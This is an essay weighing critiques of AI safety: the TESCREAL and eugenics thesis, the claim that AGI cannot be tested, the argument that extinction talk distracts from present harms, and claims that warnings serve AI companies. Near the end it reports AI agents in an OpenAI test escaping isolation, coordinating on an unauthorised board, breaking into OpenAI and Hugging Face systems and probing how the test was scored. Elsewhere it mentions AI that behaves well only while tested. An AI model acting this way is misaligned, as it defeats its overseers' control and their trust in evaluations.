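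Even where a movement clearly descends from eugenics, it matters which eugenic ideas it kept. Most people condemn eugenics because governments sterilised people against their will, on the basis of bad science and contempt for the poor, the disabled and other races. Transhumanists usually say that they reject all this and want to leave enhancement to individuals and parents. That is a large difference, since a couple who choose among their own embryos have not forced anything on anyone else. But if nearly all parents who could afford it selected for predicted intelligence, people might come to regard a child with Down's syndrome as the result of somebody's negligence, even without any government order.

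Berlivet (2025), reviewing twenty years of historical research, warns that people too often conflate the histories of eugenics, heredity and race. Huxley, for example, led a eugenics society, but he had also co-written *We Europeans* (1935), a book attacking the Nazis' racial theories. A transhumanist who inherited ideas from Huxley therefore did not necessarily inherit racism, and anyone who wants to make that charge needs evidence about the transhumanist.

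### Whether the prejudices survive

Gebru and Torres do offer such evidence, much of it from the Extropians' email list in the 1990s. According to Globaia, leading figures ranked races by intelligence on the list, while other members worried that the press might call the movement racist or neo-Nazi.

Bostrom wrote the most notorious of these messages in 1996. He was defending blunt phrasing, and his example was the statement that black people are more stupid than white people. He said he liked the sentence and thought it was true, and he used a racist slur when describing how others would hear it. In January 2023, after learning that somebody was searching the archive, he published the message himself with an apology. He called the email disgusting, repudiated it completely and said it had not represented his views even then. He denied supporting eugenics as people commonly understand the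 term. But he also said he would leave the debate over whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups to people who knew more, and many readers thought this spoiled the apology.

The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom's words within days. Oxford also investigated. According to a passage from its findings that Bostrom posted on his website, the university concluded in August 2023 that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere.

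Two weeks after the apology, Torres drew a broader lesson in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. They wrote that if powerful people in rich countries carried out the longtermist programme, the result would be "more or less indistinguishable" from what the old eugenicists wanted. This is a prediction about policy, and a philosopher's email from 1996 is poor evidence for it. To support it, someone would have to show how work on, say, pandemic prevention or AI testing leads to that result.

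Bostrom's published work is more relevant than the email, because other people built on it. His 2002 paper *Existential Risks* lists "dysgenic" pressures among the ways humanity might fail to reach its potential. The worry was that if less intellectually accomplished people have more children for long enough, the species might become more fertile and less clever. This was a central preoccupation of Galton's followers. Bostrom gave the danger little weight, because measured IQ had been rising and he thought evolution worked too slowly to matter before other changes overtook it.

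The fascination with IQ extends beyond Bostrom. Cremer, an insider critic who had worked on existential risk, has described an internal system for scoring people in effective altruism. A candidate with an IQ of 100, the average, would lose points, and only an IQ above 120 could earn them. The scheme did not involve race or breeding, but it used a single number as a measure of how much good someone was likely to do, and people who know the history of IQ testing understandably recoil from it.

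In a more recent case, the Guardian reported in June 2024 that several speakers at Manifest, a conference about prediction markets, where people bet on future events, had links to eugenics or scientific racism. One was the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly, who had published a paper called *Defending eugenics*. The conference was held at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley run by Lightcone Infrastructure, which also runs LessWrong. Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone, disputed parts of the article. The conference had its own organisers, and one of them, Austin Chen, publicly defended the choice of guests. Some attendees wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the racism at the conference had disturbed them.

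These incidents show that some influential people in these circles held racist views or didn't mind associating with people who did, but not how common such views are. Quotations from prominent people can't establish the claim in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* that discriminatory attitudes "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI". Researchers would have to survey the people doing the work to find out, and preferably compare them with other engineers or academics of the same age and background.

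Later scholars have nonetheless built on the thesis. *Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who studied how European thinkers' definitions of the human excluded black people. It argues that the humanity AI safety researchers want to save also excludes black people. This claim is worth investigating, for instance by checking which harms safety researchers study and whom those harms affect. But *Whose Safety?* relies on Gebru and Torres for its account of the field's roots, so it does not independently support that account.

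### Whether ideology drives the race to AGI

The wish to build a thinking machine is older than most of the ideologies in the TESCREAL bundle. In 1955, two years before Huxley's essay on transhumanism, the researchers who named the field of artificial intelligence hoped for machines capable of the most advanced human thought.

Gebru and Torres have a good answer to this. Early promises of human-level AI went unmet, funding dried up, and respectable researchers avoided the subject for decades. The people who revived it were often transhumanists. Goertzel, who later wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007 and hoped for a "transhuman" version. Shane Legg, who had suggested the term "AGI" to him, co-founded DeepMind in 2010. It is now Google's main AI laboratory. DeepMind's founders got early money from Thiel after approaching him at his house following the Singularity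 Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute had helped to start.

Belief probably mattered a great deal in 2010, because hardly anyone but believers would pay for such a project. Belief explains less of what came later. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and Microsoft then reportedly put another $10 billion into OpenAI. Investors who see that growth can want a share of the profits without having any opinion about posthumans. Even if every believer gave up the TESCREAL ideas, the companies would still have customers, shareholders and rivals.

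If Gebru and Torres are right about the early years, it is also harder to treat the safety researchers and the builders as separate groups, since several of the same patrons supported both. The researchers' warnings could still be true, because a person can help start a project out of a silly hope and later be right that it is dangerous.

### Testing a system that has no defined job

The paper also makes an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. Gebru and Torres point out that engineers test a product against a description of what it is for. Suppose a company builds a program that spots disease in cassava leaves from photographs. Engineers can specify the crop, the camera, the lighting and the rate of missed cases that farmers can tolerate. They can then photograph several thousand leaves, count the program's mistakes and tell whether it fails. A farmer who uses it on tomatoes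 knows that nobody tested it on that crop.

AGI has no such description. Its would-be builders don't agree on what it is. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while Goertzel and his co-editor wanted a program with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. If a system is supposed to do anything in any circumstances, engineers can't list the conditions in which it has to work. The Center for Genetics and Society quotes the paper's abstract, which concludes that such undefined systems "cannot be appropriately tested for safety".

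Their example is Galactica, a language model that Meta released in 2022 and advertised as able to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and do much else. Users soon got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense, including about eating crushed glass, and Meta withdrew the public demo after three days. This shows that Meta tested the system badly, but it is weaker evidence that nobody could have tested it well, since members of the public found the faults within days by typing in questions.

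People who work on AI safety concede much of the argument. *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI*, a former research engineer's essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, makes the same contrast between AGI and ordinary engineering. The designer of a bridge knows that it must stand up and not sway more than a fixed amount under a given load. The essay's answer to what an artificial Jeff Bezos is supposed to be doing at a given moment is "Nobody knows!" This is the whole point, according to the essay, because people want such a machine to work out what to do for itself.

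In the same month as the TESCREAL paper, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and others argued in the journal Science that governments should prepare for AI systems that nobody can safely test. Their reason differed from that paper's: a sufficiently capable system pursuing long-term goals might realise that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over. Defining the system's task precisely would not solve this problem, since even an AI that only had to manage a power station could deceive its inspectors.

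The lack of a defined scope rules out a general certificate of safety, the kind a regulator can give a lift or a heart valve, but testers can still check for particular dangers one at a time. They need not know every proper use of a chatbot to know that it shouldn't explain how to make a pandemic virus. Similarly, nobody can list everything a new doctor will have to do in a forty-year career, yet hospitals examine doctors, supervise them at first and restrict what they may do alone.

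Researchers who still want to build AGI have to settle for a more limited assurance of safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, concentrates on severe risks because "we cannot wait to observe them happening in the wild" before deciding what to do. It proposes combining several safeguards into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. Gebru and Torres would say that researchers should instead build tools for defined tasks from the start. They have a point that such tools can lose out to the pursuit of AGI. Globaia cites Lesan, a small company that translates Ethiopian languages. Its technology chief said investors walked away because they assumed OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although the large models perform poorly in those languages.

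One can prefer Lesan without accepting the eugenics thesis. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites Gebru and Torres but argues mostly on scientific grounds that AGI is too vague a goal to organise a field around and that researchers should choose more specific ones. On this point the critics are close to the most worried safety advocates. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and so does Yudkowsky. Brennan reasonably asks how Torres would enforce a moratorium without the threats of force for which Torres criticises Yudkowsky.

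### What an idea's origins can show

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Galton, for example, developed the statistical idea of correlation while studying how people inherit their traits, and medical researchers now use it to find out which drugs work. The idea is sound regardless of why he wanted it.

Gebru and Torres can avoid the fallacy by using the history more modestly, for example to discount testimony. If a man is sure that superintelligent machines will abolish illness, but in his teens he joined a group whose members all hoped for this, his certainty should impress us less. The same is true of someone who learned on LessWrong to expect doom. In both cases we should judge the argument itself. Hinton and Bengio found the argument for AI risk persuasive, though neither came from any of the seven movements.

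The history of eugenics can also help identify unexamined assumptions. Eugenicists treated intelligence as a single quantity and thought more of it was always better. Some writers on superintelligence do sound like that, and pointing this out is useful. But the case for worrying about AI does not depend on those assumptions, because a program that can break into computers and copy itself is dangerous whether or not intelligence can be measured as a single quantity.

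Huxley's own career suggests that a movement's links to a eugenicist are not enough to make it eugenic. In 1961, while he was still president of the Eugenics Society, he helped to found the World Wildlife Fund. Torres calls for humility and "attunement to nature", and nobody would think it fair to call this second-wave eugenics because of Huxley's role in conservation. Torres could answer that conservationists dropped Huxley's plans for improving the human species, whereas transhumanists kept them. That is a good answer, but it depends entirely on what transhumanists want now, which anyone can find out and object to without knowing about Huxley.

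## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics of AI safety argue that focusing on extinction from AI takes attention, money or regulation away from the harms AI does now. Unlike most moral objections to longtermism, this distraction argument is a claim about cause and effect, so surveys, search records and lists of new laws can count for or against it.

### The argument since 2023

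The Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause had more than 2,000 signatories, including Bengio and Elon Musk, when Gebru's institute, DAIR, replied on 31 March 2023. DAIR (2023) wrote that "it is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse." It said that companies were already exploiting workers and taking other people's data, that synthetic media were spreading, and that a few people were gaining too much power. DAIR wanted governments to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce. It also wanted the people most affected, such as artists whose stolen work companies profit from, to have a say.

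DAIR complained that the letter addressed none of these harms. That was a little unfair, because the signatories had called for watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic, and DAIR agreed with them. Margaret Mitchell, a former colleague of Gebru's whose work the letter cited, made a better complaint, about priorities. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

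Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who is president of the Signal Foundation, called Hinton's alarm a distraction from more pressing threats when he left Google in May 2023 to warn that AI could destroy humanity (Fast Company Middle East, *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*). Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes a longer version of her argument from an interview with Slate. She said that low-wage workers, black people, women and disabled people already suffer from these systems, and that waiting for a danger that also threatens the most privileged person in the world implies that the harm to everyone else doesn't matter until then.

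Whittaker is right that governments often act late when only poor people are suffering. But someone can fear extinction without wanting help for those people to be delayed, and extinction would also kill the workers she is worried about. Her argument is mainly about whose suffering counts, and it offers little evidence on whether warnings like Hinton's make governments do less for those workers.

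In June 2023, Nature's editors tried to explain how talk of extinction could distract from present harms. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* makes two objections to "doomsday talk". The editors argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation, and that it also lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Four AI researchers proposed a simpler mechanism in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. People and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a frightening topic can draw attention away from surveillance and disinformation.

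The argument has changed little since. Bender told the BBC in May 2026 that AI companies are in effect saying "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said that executives market their products as superintelligent "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems", and lobby to regulate themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them.

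People who make the distraction argument may mean any of three things. The first is that individuals who read about extinction worry less about present harms such as biased hiring software. The second is that newspapers and politicians talk about extinction when they would otherwise have talked about those harms. The third is that donors and lawmakers do less about those harms because they fund other work or write laws that cover only the most powerful models. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a voter might still be angry that a program rejected her job application while the parliamentary committee that could help her spends its year on superintelligence.

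### The premises

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the press version of the argument as explicit premises. Most of them are academic philosophers, but Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, the organisation DAIR was answering, so he has a stake in the result. They drew on Nature's editorial, remarks by Gebru and others at a 2023 conference, and a blog post by Thorstad, who thinks politicians use existential risk to distract from their failure to deal with present problems.

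In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate discussions of policy while arguing for self-regulation.
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Politicians concentrate their bills on AI that may exist later.

Another premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Swoboda and colleagues doubt them all. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether, even if so, it would draw attention away from present harms.

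People who doubt that talk of extinction distracts from present harms accept that investment in AI grew. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm about extinction, and nobody has shown that the alarm caused the investment. They also accept that executives are prominent in the debate, but point out that executives in other industries have long dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down, as tobacco companies did. Academics, politicians and people from civil society also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

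Their evidence about how companies frame the discussion is thinner. They cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in 2024 called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. This shows that Google cares about embarrassment, but a company can apologise publicly for a bad product and still prefer to talk to legislators about AI systems that don't exist yet.

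California has been used as a test of whether talk of extinction distracts politicians from present harms. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models and signed several on deepfakes and other fake content. The argument is that he would have done the reverse if extinction talk crowded out present harms. However, legislators had spent months passing the bill he vetoed, so it did take up some of their time. Newsom also complained that the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as disruptive, which is close to what AI ethics scholars say about such laws.

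Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", but they concede that talk of existential risk could cause some distraction. Someone worried about discrimination may want companies to remove prejudice from their training data, while someone worried about losing control of AI may think that wouldn't help prevent it, so an agency with one budget would have to choose between these priorities. A critic could also defend only one of the four effects, the one about politicians, since one real effect might be enough to distract.

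### How unlikely a disaster has to be

Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gave Nature's editors a different answer in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). He starts from the risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency room doctors follow this rule when they admit many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because sending home someone who has had one is much worse.

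Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before the launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk closer to one in 100. Price wants a much stricter standard for a technology that might kill everyone. As a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk, he suggests the rate in commercial aviation, which is roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. Even at that rate, the expected loss in a world of eight billion people would be 800 lives.

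By this standard, a scientist who wants governments to take the risk seriously need only show that it isn't tiny, but one who wants them to set it aside must be nearly certain. Price argues that Nature's editors could not have had the expertise to be that certain. He calls it "little short of reckless" that they dismissed the worry as "fearmongering" and compared it to a magician's sleight of hand.

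The obvious objection to Price's argument is that it is a Pascal's mugging. He answers much as Belfield did, that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. This answer works only if we trust those experts, and Price admits that there are major figures on both sides. Still, serious disagreement is enough for his argument, because when experts disagree we are nowhere near certain that there is no danger.

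Price therefore gives a good reason to keep talking about extinction. He doesn't show that doing so has no drawbacks, and his principle could even justify diverting some attention from present harms, since it implies that people with limited time should spend more of it on the worst outcomes. He would prefer researchers to work on present and future risks together, because the same institutions will have to govern both and decisions made now may restrict what people can do later.

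### Three experiments with headlines

The claim about individuals is the easiest to test. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in all. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice. They registered their hypotheses before each experiment, which makes it harder to pick out whichever results look interesting.

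One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about AI's immediate problems, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would see different content in the same tone. In February, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. From May, they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened.

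The table shows how many points the extinction headlines moved ratings relative to the control group. The last column is a P value, which measures how easily chance alone could produce a difference that large. Researchers usually call a result significant if this value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values because they tested 69 hypotheses, enough that a few would look significant by luck.

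| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
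| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Their ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm did not fall, and in February those ratings rose too. In June, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

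In the May experiment, people who had read about extinction expected immediate harms to have less impact, as the distraction argument predicts, but the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The June experiment was larger, and each participant rated every statement about a kind of harm instead of one chosen at random, which should give a steadier measure. The fall did not appear there, so it was probably a fluke. But the June participants were all American, so if the fall in May came from the British participants, the June experiment could not have detected it. Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is more careful than the title of their article.

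These experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people indifferent to deepfakes or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about institutions. A person filling in a questionnaire can rate every danger ten out of ten, but a legislative committee with time for four hearings, or an editor with one front page, has to choose among them. The participants also saw the headlines once and answered soon afterwards, while ministers and journalists may hear about superintelligence every week for years, often from people they know.

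### Searches, followers and governments

Swoboda and colleagues rely on an analysis from late 2023 for evidence about institutions. Its author worked in AI governance and admitted to being closer to the people worried about extinction than to those in AI ethics. The author looked at Google searches, Twitter followers, new policies, grants and a parallel with environmentalism, and called each kind of evidence weak on its own.

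The analysis of searches used data from the start of 2022. Directly comparing searches for extinction with searches for algorithmic bias would be misleading, because news about AI in general could increase both. The author therefore used a causal model in which general interest in AI affects interest in extinction, and both affect interest in a third topic, such as bias or Timnit Gebru. The model estimates how much interest in the third topic changes with interest in extinction when general interest in AI stays the same.

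Most of the estimated effects were too small to distinguish from zero. When interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), searches for Bender rose by about 0.4 standard deviations and searches for Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, by about 0.3. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 (plausible range 0.1 to 0.4). The author named copyright as the possible exception, but noted that people search for it for many reasons unrelated to AI. But searches for "AI ethics" also fell, by 0.1, and the range for that estimate excluded zero too.

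The model works only if nothing outside it affects both kinds of search, and the author conceded that something probably does. If a newspaper ran a profile of Bender in which she mocked predictions of extinction, readers might look up both her and the predictions. The model would then wrongly indicate that interest in extinction had made people curious about Bender.

The results for copyright and AI ethics also show why the two sides can disagree about the same figures. Searches for both topics rose a good deal after the spring of 2023, when extinction got into the news, even though, by the model's estimate, interest in extinction had held them back. Similarly, a newspaper might go from running ten stories a month about AI, five of them about discrimination, to running forty, eight of them about discrimination. Its readers would get more coverage of discrimination, but the subject's share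 would have fallen from a half to a fifth. Critics who complain of distraction may have the share in mind, while defenders of AI safety usually point to the total.

Most of the other evidence from 2023 concerns the total attention, funding and policy work devoted to present harms. Whittaker, Bender and other critics gained Twitter followers faster during and after the weeks when extinction was in the news than before. AI ethics organisations continued to receive large grants. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference.

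The best evidence for distraction came from the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to belittle present harms, but thought national governments and existing international bodies could handle them better. That division of labour is sensible if those governments and bodies do deal with those harms. But ministers and the press paid attention to the summit, and a researcher who studies discrimination would have had reason to feel left out.

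Environmental campaigners rarely call climate change a distraction from air pollution, although air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. The comparison with AI is of limited help because hardly any of these campaigners doubt that climate change is happening, whereas many AI ethics scholars doubt that AI could cause extinction at all.

### The alarm of September 2026

All this evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, when extinction was in the news much less than it was after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, quotes a New York Times headline about how humans are supposed to process the possibility that AI could end humanity, and a Financial Times headline about why AI's creators fear extinction. O'Connell had met many of the people who first issued such warnings a decade earlier, when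 hardly anyone outside their circle was listening. He thinks they are no longer remotely fringe.

In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argued that journalists covering AI assumed the people making the technology must know best. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a greater than 10 per cent chance of extinction was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only answer "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks critics such as Bender get ignored or pigeonholed as sceptics. His complaint is about whom journalists believe as well as what they cover, so counting stories about present harms such as deepfakes would not answer it.

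Others with quite different priorities also made the distraction argument that month. Marcus (2026) wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made AI's real harms worse. Yet he was glad that Coxon had let the public know what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic think, which is useful to anyone who wants to hold the companies to account. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, called the warnings "much more science fiction than science" in an interview reported in Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. He feared that they would distract engineers from improving testing and safeguards, including those against cyberattacks. Many AI safety researchers work on such testing and safeguards, so Ng disagrees with how they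 describe the danger more than with their work.

To find out whether the alarm of 2026 drew attention away from present harms, someone would have to count stories, hearings and bills on particular harms before and after Coxon's resignation, and compare them with the growth in attention to AI as a whole. Even a clear result would not settle the main disagreement, because calling extinction a distraction implies that it deserves less attention than it gets. Coxon put the chance of human extinction by the end of the decade at about 10 per cent, and someone who believes him will think it right for extinction to displace other subjects in the news for a while. Ng would think the coverage of extinction wasted even if every other harm got as much coverage as before.

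The distraction argument is most convincing when applied to lawmaking, because legislators have to choose what a law covers. A law that applies only to the largest models would not help a woman rejected by a small company's hiring program because of her sex, while requiring companies to remove prejudice from their training data would do little to stop a capable model from breaking into other people's computers. Some proposals avoid this choice, such as DAIR's 2023 demand that companies answer for whatever their systems produce, which would apply both to a chatbot that slanders someone and to one that explains how to make a pandemic virus.

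## Whether warnings of catastrophe serve the AI companies

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Goudarzi (2023) reports that Hinton and more than 350 researchers, executives and others also signed it. Companies rarely warn that their products might kill everyone, and critics explain this with three claims that they often treat as one. They say that warnings advertise the product by making it sound powerful, that talk of machines acting by themselves hides the people responsible, and that people who feared AI sped up its development by helping to found, fund and staff the companies. A warning can help a company and still be sincere, or even correct, so evidence for one of these claims often has little bearing on the others.

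### Warnings as advertising

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who directs research at DAIR, argue in their book *The AI Con* (2025) that "doomerism" is a kind of hype. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender explains that saying a system will kill us all implies that it is very powerful. She thinks optimists and pessimists agree that AI is imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about how it will turn out. The book opens with a Senate forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to a disaster such as human extinction. Hanna considers this the wrong question when people were already using automated systems to choose military targets and make pornographic fakes.

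Gebru sees a more specific purpose. She told Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, that the executives' "coded message" is that AI will bring utopia if they control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She believes OpenAI and Anthropic were "amping up this rhetoric" because they wanted defence contracts and were preparing to sell shares to the public. She then said they were also using it as an excuse not to sell shares. If both selling shares and delaying the sale count as evidence of self-interest, it is hard to see what would count against her theory.

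Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who wanted to slow AI down gave the companies "essentially free publicity" by announcing that AGI was near. He mostly discusses the effects of these warnings rather than the motives behind them. He thinks they also helped convince the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. This is plausible, since governments want powerful weapons, but Marcus says only that hype was "perhaps in part" the reason for the Defense Department's aggressive pursuit of the technology.

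Warnings that AI is dangerous attract some buyers more than others. A defence ministry may want the most powerful system on the market, but a hospital buying software to summarise patients' notes does not want a program that might escape its operators' control. Finding out whether warnings help sales overall would require studying how orders and valuations changed after the most prominent warnings.

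People also feared thinking machines long before AI companies existed. Ball's essay in Prospect cites Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) and Karel Čapek's play *RUR* (1920), in which mass-produced workers wipe out humanity. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded. Ball thinks the industry has exploited an audience already primed by such stories. He may be right, but in that case the companies are at most profiting from a fear they did not invent.

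Many of the people giving these warnings have also left the companies. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* lists Hinton, who quit Google in 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 over its conduct, and several others before Coxon. It also describes the aftermath of Coxon's resignation, including a bill Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for people who work on it. Big companies can sometimes benefit from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, but no company would benefit from a law that imprisons its engineers.

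Alex Turner fits the advertising theory especially badly. He resigned from Google DeepMind over its contract with the Pentagon, which he said lacked binding restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Gebru and Hanna worry about these kinds of harm too, but Turner also told Shapira, in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, that he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in four.

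Resignations are evidence about the motives of the people who resign, and executives who stay may have other motives. But Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* argues that some critics dismissed warnings about AI too easily. It describes mostly left-leaning critics who reacted to Coxon by saying that the industry was just trying to scare them. The article shares some of this suspicion, and compares the insiders' habit of quoting probabilities of extinction to the way start-up founders pitch fantastical profits to investors.

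### Who answers for what a machine does

Bender argues that attributing companies' actions to AI hides the people responsible and makes the systems sound more impressive than they are. For example, people say that "AI needs lots and lots of data" when they mean that companies are amassing data to build their products, and they say that AI is thirsty when the companies are using the water.

The worst AI incident of 2026 is a good test of her argument. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser. It had tried to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Singal reports in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that they escaped, worked together in ways the company had not anticipated, and broke into OpenAI's infrastructure and Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. OpenAI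 did not notice until Hugging Face told it.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at working out how the test was scored, and less at stealing the answers.

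Bender could fairly describe this incident as the result of what people did. OpenAI's staff built programs that could break into computers, put them in an enclosure that failed to contain them, and failed to monitor them. A headline about rogue agents leaves this out. But the headline "OpenAI hacks Hugging Face" would also mislead readers by suggesting that someone at OpenAI chose the target. Engineers who want to prevent another attack need to know both what the staff neglected and what the programs did without instructions.

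Describing a machine as acting by itself doesn't have to excuse its owner. When we say that a dog bit the postman, we still expect the owner to pay. Warnings can even make a company easier to blame, because an executive who has said for years that his systems might escape human control can't easily claim to be surprised if they do.

Some safety researchers share the worry about who controls AI. Stephen Casper, who is about to join Harvard's Kennedy School, is less concerned about rogue superintelligence than about a handful of companies using very powerful AI while everyone else grows weaker. He told Shapira, in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, that he would like to halt research on making superintelligent systems "intelligently aligned with their creators' goals". Casper argues that an AI that obeys its creators perfectly is also dangerous if they have too much power.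 Most safety researchers would find his position perverse, because they think the main danger is an AI that ignores its creators.

### Building what they feared

The strongest evidence supports the claim that people who feared AI helped to build the industry. People with ties to EA or to Yudkowsky's institute gave early funding to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Gebru told Duran that Musk, Thiel and Tallinn have talked about AI as an existential risk since they began investing in it. In 2015, the year Musk co-founded OpenAI, Gebru asked him whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every human but AI could.

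Few of these people seem to have wanted an AI race. According to a line quoted in a reader discussion at Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists, it was "the one thing everyone was trying to avoid" in the early 2010s.

Holly Elmore blames them more harshly than Gebru does, because she thinks they were right about the danger. She runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a treaty to pause development of the most advanced AI, and puts the chance of disaster at 50 to 60 per cent. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she told Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic, she called him a sellout. She suspects that many people who own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI hope their side will win and bring about a new world, which she likens to a coup against everyone on Earth. She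 is partly guessing at what other people secretly want, and Shapira, a member of her organisation, objects when she psychoanalyses her opponents.

The usual defence is that powerful AI was coming anyway, so it was better for careful people to be among those building it. This has some merit, since the design behind today's language models came from eight researchers at Google in 2017, and Google did not need effective altruists to pay for it. But the believers who backed DeepMind early on may have brought the race forward by several years, though nobody can say how many.

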